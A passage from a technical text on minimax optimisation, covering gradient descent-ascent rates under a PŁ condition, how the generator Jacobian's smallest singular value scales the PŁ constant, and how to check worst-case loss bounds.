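| GDA rates under the PŁ condition | A steep enough gradient in y | Apply only under a further condition on the generator |
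| Limit on how much the loss can change within the radius | Bounded outputs and a loss with bounded slope | Still holds |

The condition in the fourth row concerns how the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. Let J be the matrix of these responses and g the gradient of the objective with respect to the outputs. The gradient with respect to the parameters is then Jᵀg. If the smallest singular value of J is σ, the length of Jᵀg is at least σ times that of g. A PŁ constant μ for the outputs therefore becomes at least σ²μ for the parameters, provided there are no constraints. If σ is zero, Jᵀg can vanish while g is large, and the ascent then stops although better samples exist. A small positive σ is also a problem, because halving it divides the guaranteed PŁ constant by four, and the theoretical step ratio grows with the square of the condition number.

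Zhang and colleagues assume an exact maximiser, which leaves this question open. Wen and Yang prove that their own algorithm converges to stationary points, using a bound on the error of its inner maximiser. Any generator within the radius gives a valid lower limit on the worst-case loss, so a user can check a result by fixing x and running the ascent again from several starting points, which may reveal a worse case. An approximate multiplier does not give a matching upper limit, because that would require the global maximum of the penalised problem.
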